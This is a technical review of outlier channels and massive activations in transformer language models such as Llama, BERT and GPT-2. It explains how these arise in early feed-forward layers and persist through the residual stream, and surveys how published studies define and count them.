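# Outlier channels in large language models: why a few dominate performance and which neurons create them

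## What channels, neurons and outliers are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Most such models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise that list in a series of similar steps called blocks. Each position in the list is a channel. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 2,048 channels. Most channels hold values smaller than 1, but a handful, called outlier channels, hold values from about twenty to several thousand times the typical size. They are at the same positions whatever the text. Setting a few of them to zero can make a working model produce gibberish, and researchers have traced some of the largest values to single units and single weights in one early layer. But models trained in ways that leave almost no outliers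 predict text about as well as ordinary ones.

### One token's path through a block

The Llama design is the usual example because other open models, such as Qwen and Mistral, follow it closely. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. A lookup table first turns the token into an embedding, a vector x with d channels. x then becomes a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes its output from a copy of x and adds that output back to x. Each block makes two additions, one from its attention layer and one from its feed-forward layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, so its final vector is the original embedding plus 64 contributions.

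Each layer begins by normalising its copy of the stream. Llama uses RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation:

n_j = w_j · x_j / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √( (x_1² + … + x_d²)/d + ε )

Here x_j is the value in channel j, w_j is a weight that the model learned for that channel, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normalisation removes the vector's overall size and keeps only the proportions between channels. Leaving w_j aside, no normalised value can exceed √d, which is about 45 for 2,048 channels. So if one channel of a token has a value of several thousand, the attention layer receives a moderate value for that channel and values near zero for the token's other channels, while the stream keeps the original huge value.

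Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. It works in parallel units called heads. In each head, three learned matrices turn every token's normalised vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The share of attention that token t gives to token s is

A_ts = exp(q_t · k_s / √d_head) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d_head)

where d_head is the length of a query and the sum over r covers token t and everything before it, since later tokens are hidden. (Llama also rotates queries and keys to mark their positions.) This formula is the softmax. Its shares are always positive and always add up to one, which means that a head cannot attend to nothing. The very first token has only itself to attend to. Each head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares, and one more matrix combines the heads into a vector u with d channels. The stream is now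 x + u.

The feed-forward layer then treats each token on its own. It normalises the stream again, with a separate set of weights, to get h = RMSNorm(x + u), and computes

y = W_down( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

which is the notation of Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. W_gate and W_up are matrices with m rows and d columns, so each widens the vector from d numbers to m. In Llama-3.2-1B, m is 8,192. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)), which acts on every number separately. It leaves large positive numbers nearly alone and squashes large negative ones towards zero: 5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03. The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. W_down, the down-projection, has d rows and m columns and brings the result back to d channels. What leaves the block is x + u + y.

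BERT, the Google model in which researchers first studied these outliers closely, normalises after each addition instead of before each layer. It uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the channels and adds a learned bias to each one. Its feed-forward layer has one input matrix and no gate.

### Neurons and channels

The m numbers in the wide middle of the feed-forward layer are its neurons. Neuron k has the value

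a_k = SiLU(g_k · h) × (p_k · h)

where g_k and p_k are row k of W_gate and row k of W_up. Channel j then receives

y_j = Σ_k W_down[j, k] · a_k

A neuron therefore takes input from all channels through two rows of weights and writes to all channels through one column. Its value exists only inside one layer for one token, and neuron 1417 of one block has no connection with neuron 1417 of the next. Channel 894, by contrast, is the same running sum from the first block to the last.

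Neurons also differ from channels in that SiLU acts on them one at a time, so it matters which neuron holds which value. No comparable operation singles out a channel. One could rotate the whole residual stream, mixing every channel with every other, and rotate the matrices to match, and the model would give the same predictions. RMSNorm does not prevent this, because a rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged and the weights w_j can move into the matrix that follows. Individual channels should therefore have no special significance, so it is odd that outliers line up with them. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) set out this expectation, reported that real models violate it, and tentatively attributed the violation to Adam, the standard training algorithm.

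Papers often don't distinguish channels from neurons in their terminology. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) uses "outlier neurons" for coordinates of BERT's hidden vectors, which are channels. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) and *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) call channels "features". *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature dimensions" for both channels and neurons. The most confusing case is *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which locates a weight of Llama-7B by two numbers, 3968 and 7003, and calls each a "channel index", although the first refers to a channel and the second to a neuron. One caption in that paper also swaps row and column, but the coordinates it lists for use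 in code have the channel as the row, which agrees with the formula above.

### What counts as an outlier

People use "outlier" to mean at least four different things. Two of them concern values in the residual stream, and the invented example below shows how they differ. Each row is a token, each column is a channel, and the numbers are possible values in the stream after a middle block.

| Token | Channel 0 | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
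|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | −9.1 | 0.2 | 1,400 | −0.1 |
| cat | −0.4 | −7.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| sat | 0.1 | −8.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| . | 0.2 | −8.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Channel 1 is an all-token outlier: its values are around twenty times the typical size in every row. Channel 3 has ordinary values in three rows and an enormous one in the row for "The". That enormous value is a massive activation, and a token that has one, like "The" here, is called a spike token. Which of the two channels stands out depends on how a study summarises its data. Channel 3 has a mean magnitude over tokens of about 350, compared with 8.5 for channel 1, but its median is only 0.6, compared with 8.6 for channel 1.

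Published criteria differ in the same way. Dettmers and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. That is at least 123 tokens in a passage of 2,048, so a channel that is large only at the first token does not count. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead looked for single values that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude or more. Channel 1 in the table never comes close to that. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied both criteria to Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and found no channel that met both.

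In GPT-2, one channel can apparently be both kinds at once. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes channels in that model that are large at every position and largest at the first.

Neurons can also have outliers. Suppose that neuron 6 of an early block reaches 700 at the token "The", and that the down-projection entry in row 3, column 6 is 2. Their product supplies the 1,400 in channel 3. The 700 belongs to the vector a and disappears once the layer has finished, whereas the 1,400 stays in the stream until a later layer subtracts it. An and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama-2-7B, where extreme neuron values appeared only in a few early and late layers, but extreme channel values appeared all through the middle layers.

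The 2 in that example is a weight. Weights are fixed after training and don't depend on the input, so outliers among them need their own definition. An and colleagues set the threshold at 1,000 times the average magnitude of the weight's row. Kovaleva and colleagues examined the scaling factors and biases of LayerNorm in BERT, and flagged channels where both were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Yu and colleagues use the narrower term "super weight" for a single down-projection entry whose removal wrecks the model, even if other entries are larger.

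### Perplexity, ablation and attention sinks

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each actual next token, so a model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. Ablation means removing part of a model, usually by setting it to zero, and measuring what changes. Papers also call this disabling or pruning, and Luo and colleagues call it clipping. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also use "ablation" to mean training a new model with one design choice changed.

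An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They attribute sinks to the softmax, which makes the attention shares add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is visible to all the others. When Llama-2-13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens as well lowered it to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, which supports the claim that their meaning matters little. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a token a sink only if it receives heavy attention and carries little information.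 Spike tokens are very often sinks, but "spike" refers to a quantity in the residual stream and "sink" to one in the attention shares.

### How the research developed

In a paper posted in November 2020, Luo and colleagues reported channels in BERT and its relative RoBERTa that held the most extreme value in nearly every token's vector, and linked them to how the models encode position. In 2021 Kovaleva and colleagues showed that such channels stay at the same place in the vector from layer to layer and that disabling them severely damages the model. The same year, Timkey and van Schijndel reported extreme channels in GPT-2.

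Outlier channels were a curiosity of BERT-sized models until 2022, when Dettmers and colleagues found that they made it hard to run large models with 8-bit numbers. These numbers have only 255 levels, so a single huge value stretches the scale until the small values all round to the same few levels. To avoid this, they kept the outlier channels in 16 bits.

Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguished massive activations from these all-token outliers in 2024, and later that year Yu and colleagues traced massive activations to super weights. This work shifted the focus from identifying large channels to explaining what makes them large.

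Three papers from 2026 trace the outliers to specific layers and neurons. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe early feed-forward layers that amplify any input pointing in one direction. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also find that the outliers originate in a single layer, but attribute them partly to the normalisation just before the feed-forward computation. Mao and colleagues narrow the trigger to one input channel and, in Llama-3.2-1B, the output to the column of one dominant neuron.

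Three papers place the origin of massive activations in Llama-2-7B at the same point but number it differently. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it layer 2, counting from 1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call it block 4, because they also count from 1 but treat attention and feed-forward layers as separate blocks. Mao and colleagues call it block 1, because they count from 0, as the model's code does. The accounts do differ over the mechanism, though some of these differences may arise because the 2026 papers use different models for their main examples: Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B.

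## Surveys of trained models: where the outliers sit

The most direct way to study outliers is to run text through a trained model and record which values are large. The results depend on where in the block researchers measure and how large a value must be to count as an outlier, and published surveys differ on both.

### Outlier channels and model size

The best-known survey is in the LLM.int8() paper. Dettmers and colleagues examined ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and EleutherAI's GPT-J. They measured the inputs to the attention matrices and to the first feed-forward matrix, so most of their values come from the residual stream just after normalisation.

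They chose their criteria (magnitude 6, a quarter of the layers, 6% of the tokens) by trial. The cut-off is 6 because 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once every channel that reached 6 stayed in 16 bits. They then set the two percentages so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier channel. In larger models the outliers are far above the cut-off. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, a blog post about the paper, describes a channel with values between −20 and −67, while nearly all other channels have values like −0.10 or 0.08.

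The table lists the results in order of perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The last column is the median value of each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier channels | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
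| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

No model has more than seven outlier channels, but those few produce many large values. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, six channels produce about 150,000 outlier values in a passage of 2,048 tokens. Most of the channels are one-sided, with values that are always positive or always negative.

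The survey is best known for reporting a sudden change between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, which Dettmers and colleagues described as a phase shift. Outliers suddenly appear in every layer and at three quarters of the tokens, at the same model size where ordinary 8-bit methods begin to fail.

The table gives reasons to be careful with that claim. The models on either side of the step are GPT-J and a Fairseq model, which different organisations trained with different software. The Fairseq family has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the change could lie anywhere in that range. The trend below that range is also uneven, since the 1.3-billion model has outliers in more of its layers than the 2.7-billion model. Still, the change between 2.7 and 6.7 billion isn't just an effect of the cut-off, because the median value of the most common outlier also goes from −16 to −40.

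Dettmers and colleagues also suggested that how well a model predicts text may matter more than its size, because the share of layers with outliers appears to rise smoothly when plotted against perplexity. The number of outlier channels fits this explanation well. It never falls as perplexity improves, but it can fall as size increases, since GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has fewer outlier channels than Fairseq with 1.3 billion. The share of layers fits less well, because it jumps from 62% to 100% between GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model, although perplexity improves by only 0.5.

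In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested whether scale causes outlier channels, using models they trained themselves. The four fully trained models had 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They ran 20 random passages of C4 through each model and counted a channel as an outlier only if it met the LLM.int8() criteria in all 20. None of the four models had an outlier channel, and neither did any of the 6-billion-parameter variants they trained with other settings. They concluded that outliers come from particular ways of training rather than from scale. They also noted that, of two older models of nearly equal size, OPT-175B is hard to run in 8 bits and BLOOM-176B is not.

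So size alone does not produce outliers, and the 6.7 billion figure is best read as describing the models in the table. Channels can still differ in a model that has no outlier channels under this rule. When Ahmadian and colleagues switched to a relative rule, which compares each value with the spread of values at the same token, the 6-billion-parameter model had seven outlier channels. The LLM.int8() criteria also leave out massive activations, so a count of zero does not rule them out.

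### Outliers in the stream, in neurons and after normalisation

An and colleagues compiled a broader catalogue of activation, weight and attention outliers, with Llama-2-7B as the main example. They looked for activation outliers in the output of each block (the residual stream) and the input to each down-projection (the neurons), and counted a value if it exceeded 1,000 times the mean magnitude there. This threshold picks out massive activations and excludes most all-token outliers. The weight outliers of Llama-2-7B are mainly in the down-projections of block 1 and the last two blocks.

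For attention, they added up the shares that each token receives from all the others, and again set the threshold for an outlier at 1,000 times the mean. Each token gives out shares that add up to one, so the mean total is 1 and an outlier must receive more than 1,000. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, that is nearly half of all the attention in a head.

An and colleagues then checked whether the different outliers coincide:

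| Outliers compared | What they share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Down-projection weights and neuron values | neuron | 100% |
| Down-projection weights and block outputs | channel | 100% |
| Neuron values and block outputs | token | 100% |
| Block outputs and attention | token | 95% |

One would expect this if a large neuron value passes through a large weight into a channel, and the resulting massive activation then attracts attention. Agreement in position cannot establish that order of events, but later researchers used it to decide where to look for the neuron.

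All-token outliers seem to have a different origin. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) studied them in Llama models and GPT-2, separately from massive activations, averaging over 100 random samples from WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and C4. They called a channel an outlier if its mean exceeded the overall mean by more than four standard deviations and its own standard deviation was below 1/3, so that its values were all similar.

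In every model Raman and colleagues evaluated, outlier channels first appeared at the first normalisation in block 0, before any attention or feed-forward layer had run, whereas massive activations first appeared inside a feed-forward layer. The researchers then removed the massive activations and examined the two steps of normalisation separately. Multiplying each channel by its learned weight, the w_j of the RMSNorm formula, added many outlier channels, while dividing by the overall size of the vector added none. When they replaced the weights of the affected channels with the average weight or with zero, the number of outlier channels fell.

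This explains a good part of what a survey finds if it measures after normalisation, as Dettmers and colleagues did, but it can't explain everything. Sun, Chen and colleagues found all-token outliers in the residual stream of two Llama-2 models, and Kaul and colleagues found them in the stream of GPT-2. Both groups measured the stream directly, without normalising it first. Ahmadian and colleagues found that all the learned normalisation weights in the OPT model with about 6 billion parameters equal exactly 1, so they cannot enlarge one channel more than another. Yet rounding to 8 bits causes an error in that model's attention inputs almost 28 times as large as in Cohere's model of similar size. OPT's normalisation also has learned biases, which could still push single channels up. The safest conclusion is that the learned weights enlarge outlier channels and create some of them, but that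 others are already in the stream.

### Which tokens carry massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues worked out which tokens carry massive activations by running 100 passages of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, through a range of models. They sorted the models into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama-2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
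| First token, and the first full stop or line break | Llama-2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters and some words with little meaning | Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In Llama-2-7B, massive activations occur in two channels, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A text therefore has four massive activations if it contains either delimiter and two if it doesn't. The pattern is less regular in Mixtral, where massive activations also occur at words like "and" and "of", mostly early in the passage. In Llama-2-70B they can occur at digits, but only in some contexts, such as dates and years.

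Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every item in a model's vocabulary at the start of the sequence and checked whether it became a spike token. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, with vocabularies of 32,000 to about 152,000 items, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items did. Llama-2-7B had only 113 exceptions, while Qwen2.5-7B had the most, with 2,477. The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions, so whether the first token becomes one depends on its position and hardly on the word.

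The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their random initial values, probably because they appeared so rarely in training. So a token that comes first also needs an embedding shaped by training. The first token can attend only to itself. Delimiters are similar, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that many early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

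Many models are designed to receive text that begins with a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence token. Sun, Chen and colleagues left it out by default. When they added it, the massive activations of the two smaller Llama-2 models stayed at the same positions and in the same channels, but some of Mixtral's moved to the marker. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran all their models with and without the marker and found that it makes a large difference for Google's Gemma models, though more for some versions than others. Two surveys can therefore correctly report different results for the same model if only one includes the marker.

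Further training to turn a model into a chat assistant changes its massive activations little. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at the same positions and about the same size in the Llama-2 and Mistral chat models. Mixtral was the exception and lost those at line breaks.

### How the threshold changes the count

When Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the LLM.int8() criteria to their two Llama-2 models, they required a channel to qualify in more than 90 of the 100 passages. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three rules on their own models. Together these give several counts for the same networks:

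| Model | Rule | Outlier channels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | above 6, in over 25% of layers and at over 6% of tokens | 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | single values above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | 2 |
| Llama-2-13B | above 6, in over 25% of layers and at over 6% of tokens | 25 |
| Llama-2-13B | single values above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | 2 |
| Cohere 410M | above 6, with the same layer and token criteria | 0 |
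| Cohere 410M | above 4.2 instead of 6 | 1 |
| Cohere 410M | over 4 standard deviations above the token's mean | 55 |
| Cohere 6B | above 6 or above 4.2 | 0 |
| Cohere 6B | over 4 standard deviations above the token's mean | 7 |

No Llama-2 channel meets both rules, so neither count is a stricter version of the other. Changing only the rule takes the count for the 410-million-parameter Cohere model from 0 to 55. Under the relative rule, this small model has far more outlier channels than the larger one, which reverses the expected effect of size. Ahmadian and colleagues hoped to use such counts to predict which models would perform worse after 8-bit rounding, but found no clear relation under any of the rules.

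The exact definition of a massive activation usually hardly matters, because these values are far larger than everything else. All-token outliers have no such gap around them, which is why their counts vary so much. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the five largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The tenth largest was 46, the hundredth 10.6 and the median 0.2. A cut-off of 6 would admit more than a hundred values in this layer, while a cut-off of 100 admits five. Also requiring 1,000 times the median, about 200 here, leaves four. In Llama-2-13B the second-largest value is 781 and the third is 51, so any cut-off between them gives the same answer.

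Requirements other than size can also exclude a channel. Dettmers's example is a textbook outlier channel, with values that run from −20 to −67 and a standard deviation of about 16. Raman and colleagues set a limit of 1/3 on the standard deviation, so their rule, taken at face value, would exclude this channel.

Kaul and colleagues avoided thresholds by using kurtosis, a measure of how heavily a set of numbers depends on its extremes. For one token with channel values x_j and mean μ, it is

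κ = mean of (x_j − μ)⁴ / (mean of (x_j − μ)²)²

where both means run over the channels. Normally distributed values give about 3. If a single channel dwarfs all the others, κ comes close to d, the number of channels, which is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Kurtosis needs no cut-off, but it is not a count. If two channels are equally huge, κ is only about d/2, so a second outlier of the same size halves the score. Larger models also tend to score higher simply because they have more channels.

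### Large values are not always important ones

Owen and colleagues surveyed 18 open models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 3, using almost the same definition of massive activations as Sun, Chen and colleagues. Every model except OLMo-2-7B had massive activations when the input included the beginning-of-sequence token.

Owen and colleagues also set the massive activations to zero. The size of the activations turned out to be a poor predictor of the damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest values Raman and colleagues recorded in the early layers are only around 330, yet zeroing the massive activations raises perplexity on WikiText from 7.3 to more than 18,000. The Gemma 3 models have values above about 65,000, the limit of the standard 16-bit number format. Zeroing them raises perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B, but from 6.9 to 172 in the smaller Gemma-3-4B. Owen and colleagues looked for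 a way to predict which removals would do harm, but found only a weak tendency for removal to do more damage in models where the values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay level and drop at the end.

None of the surveys covers the closed models of the leading AI companies. Measuring activations requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers used models with public weights or, in Cohere's case, their own.

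## How outlier positions persist from block to block

In Llama-2-7B, channels 1415 and 2533 hold massive activations from block 1 until almost the end of the model. A channel can stay extreme for this long if an early layer writes a large value that no later layer removes, or if several layers write large values to the same channel. Both happen in Llama-style models. In BERT, which normalises the residual stream itself, outliers persist for a different reason.

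### The residual sum

Each block adds its output to the stream, so the value in channel j after n blocks is

h_j(n) = h_j(0) + o_j(0) + o_j(1) + … + o_j(n − 1)

where h_j(0) is the embedding's value in that channel and o_j(b) is the total that the two layers of block b add to it. Every channel has its own separate sum. Addition never moves a value from channel 1415 to channel 1416, so a large term stays where it is until a later term cancels it.

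The invented example below follows one channel of the first token through a model with eight blocks.

| Block | Written to the channel | Value after the block |
|---|---|---|
| (embedding) | | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,004.8 |
| 3 | −7 | 997.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,007.8 |
| 5 | −2 | 1,005.8 |
| 6 | −1,004 | 1.8 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.8 |

The right-hand column has a massive activation after each of five consecutive blocks, but the middle column has only two large writes. Someone surveying the stream would therefore find an outlier after five blocks, although only one of those blocks created it.

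Normalisation removes the vector's overall size before each later layer processes it, so a value of 1,000 doesn't make the outputs of those layers huge. They add values of ordinary size, which make little difference to a sum of 1,000.

They also make little difference to the vector's direction. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that by the end of training in Pythia-410m, a small open model from EleutherAI, three channels accounted for 99% of the squared length of the sink token's vector. Because the other thousand or so channels contribute so little, each later layer gets nearly the same normalised input for this token.

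### Evidence that the value is carried along

Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the residual stream with the separate output of each layer in a range of Llama and Qwen models. As in the example, the three largest values in the stream rise sharply in one or two early layers, stay level through the middle layers and drop near the end. The middle layers' outputs in these channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations.

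Shi and colleagues found much the same in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's values grow several hundredfold within a single block. The length of its vector and the pattern of values across channels then change little through the middle blocks.

If the residual connections carry outliers from block to block, removing those connections should keep the outliers from spreading. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in a small network in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. Large values still appeared in the early layers but mostly did not spread to the later ones. This supports the residual-sum explanation, though small networks trained on simple tasks may differ from large language models in other ways.

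There is also some evidence from a full-sized model that later blocks don't keep the channel at a set level. When Yu and colleagues deleted one weight in block 2 of Llama-7B, the massive activation shrank by 75%. If later blocks were regulating the channel, they would probably have made up the loss.

### Emergence and cancelling blocks

The residual sum explains the plateau, but the drop at the end requires a layer that subtracts from the massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one or a few such layers in each model. These layers' outputs in the affected channels are about as large as the massive activations and have the opposite sign.

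They number attention and feed-forward layers in a single sequence, where an odd index i is the attention layer of block (i − 1)/2 and an even index i is the feed-forward layer of block i/2 − 1. The table below gives their results with blocks counted from 0.

| Model | Blocks | Emergence | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | feed-forward 1 | feed-forward 30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | feed-forward 3 | feed-forward 38, attention 39 |
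| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | feed-forward 3 and 4 | feed-forward 26, attention 27 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | feed-forward 4 | feed-forward 44, 45 and 46, attention 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | feed-forward 6 | feed-forward 34 and 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | feed-forward 6 | attention 39 |

In Llama-3-8B, cancellation happens in the feed-forward layer of block 31, the model's last block. The emergence blocks of the two Llama-2 models agree with the findings of Yu and colleagues, who used a different method and located these models' super weights in blocks 1 and 3.

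In this table the massive activations always come from a feed-forward layer, but attention layers help to cancel them in four of the six models. In Qwen3-14B an attention layer cancels them alone. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own normalised vector multiplied by fixed matrices. Since that vector is nearly the same for every text, an attention layer can write nearly the same negative value each time to cancel the activation.

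The subtraction has to be fairly exact. If the stream holds 2,000 and a late layer writes −1,900, the remaining 100 is still far larger than a typical activation. Presumably this works only because massive activations vary so little, so training can produce weights that subtract the right amount.

### Repeated writing to the same channel

In some models more than one block writes a large value to the same channel. The clearest evidence is the list of super weights that Yu and colleagues published, which they compiled by looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of each down-projection. Each entry gives a block, a channel and a neuron. In three models the same channels recur in different blocks:

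| Model | Channel | Block | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 5633 | 3 | 12817 and 17439 |
| Llama-30B | 5633 | 10 | 14386 |
| OLMo-7B | 269 | 1 | 7467 |
| OLMo-7B | 269 | 2 | 8275 |
| OLMo-7B | 269 | 7 | 453 |
| OLMo-7B | 269 | 24 | 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 2 | 808 |
| Phi-3-mini | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 4 | 2723 |

Different neurons write to the same outlier channels in different blocks. In Phi-3-mini, a single neuron in block 2 has super weights for three channels, and a single neuron in block 4 has super weights for the same three. Passive carrying can't explain this, because it preserves values that a layer has already written but doesn't determine where the next layer writes. Training must have led separate layers to use the same channels.

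The list does not include the sign of each write, so the weight in block 24 of OLMo-7B could either add to the value in channel 269 or help to cancel it. The list has only one super weight each for Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, so passive carrying probably accounts for most of the persistence in those four models.

McClendon and colleagues trained a model with 51 million parameters and eight blocks, then switched off or doubled its largest channel to see what further training would do. Changing the weights that write to the channel in one layer was not enough because other layers also wrote to it, so they had to change those weights in every layer.

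*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) replaced the single residual stream with two, a "scratch" stream and a protected "commitment" stream that was supposed to stay free of outliers. Models with 160 million and 290 million parameters still developed the usual outlier in the protected stream, at the first token and in a fixed channel. So the outlier isn't simply a side effect of using one stream for everything.

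### Why outliers recur in BERT

BERT normalises the running sum itself, which shrinks large values. Suppose one of the 768 channels in BERT-base held 1,000 while the others held values around 1. LayerNorm with a weight of 1 and no bias would reduce the 1,000 to about 28. If the following layers added outputs of ordinary size, each later normalisation would shrink the value again.

The outliers last because the normalisation weights are themselves extreme at the same position in many blocks. The final step of a BERT block is

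y_j = γ_j · (x_j − μ) / σ + β_j

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's channels, and γ_j and β_j are the scaling factor and bias that the model has learned for channel j. If both are extreme for the same j in block after block, channel j can come out extreme each time, even when x_j is ordinary.

Kovaleva and colleagues found two such channels in BERT-base, 308 and 381. Channel 308 has large values in most blocks, while channel 381 stands out in only four, all in the second half of the model. Scaling factors and biases both contribute, in proportions that vary from block to block. In a brief experiment on Wikipedia text, up to 95% of the tokens had abnormally large values in these channels. The outliers remained when the researchers set some of the embedding weights to zero, along with the normalisation that follows them, so the outliers do not come from the embedding.

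The pattern is weaker in some models related to BERT. For BERT-large, Kovaleva and colleagues had to lower the share of blocks in which a channel must be extreme from half to a third. For RoBERTa, they lowered the threshold for being extreme from three standard deviations to two.

GPT-2 normalises before each layer, as Llama does, so each of its blocks ends with the feed-forward layer. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect in that layer's output matrix, which writes to the residual stream. This makes GPT-2 more like OLMo-7B, which writes the outliers repeatedly, than like BERT.

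### Channels that recur in attention weights

Attention weights also single out particular channels, as feed-forward and normalisation weights do. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) studied the attention weights of 11 models in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*. The query, key and value matrices have one column for each channel of the stream, and the output matrix, which writes back to the stream, has one row for each channel. The researchers measured the vector length of each of these columns and rows. They flagged any that were more than four standard deviations above the average for their matrix, and called a channel persistent if it was flagged in at least three blocks.

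Llama-2-7B has 54 persistent channels out of 4,096, and BERT-base has 11 out of 768. The table shows in how many blocks some of the most prominent ones qualify:

| Model | Channel | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32 blocks) | 2533 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3431 | 25 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1512 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 blocks) | 2977 | 24 | 22 | 0 | 8 |
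| Llama-3-8B | 4055 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| BERT-base (12 blocks) | 381 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT-base | 308 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Some of these channels are familiar. Channel 2533 holds massive activations in Llama-2-7B and is also the channel of that model's super weight. Channels 308 and 381 are the two BERT outliers. With so few persistent channels, it seems unlikely that all of these would reappear by chance.

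But the match is far from complete. Channel 1512 has an unusually long row in the output matrix of every block of Llama-2-7B, yet it is not one of the two channels with massive activations. In Llama-3-8B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations in channels 788, 1384 and 4062, none of which is among the three most prominent channels that Dewage and colleagues list for the model. A long row means only that attention layers can easily write large values to a channel. The amount they actually write depends on the text, and Dewage and colleagues did not measure that amount for these channels.

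### Stability across prompts

The weights determine which channels contain outliers, so these channels stay the same whatever the prompt. Another prompt may change a neuron's value, but the largest weights in its column of the down-projection stay in the same rows. If one neuron supplies most of the massive activations, the ratios between the affected channels also stay the same, since they all scale with that neuron's value.

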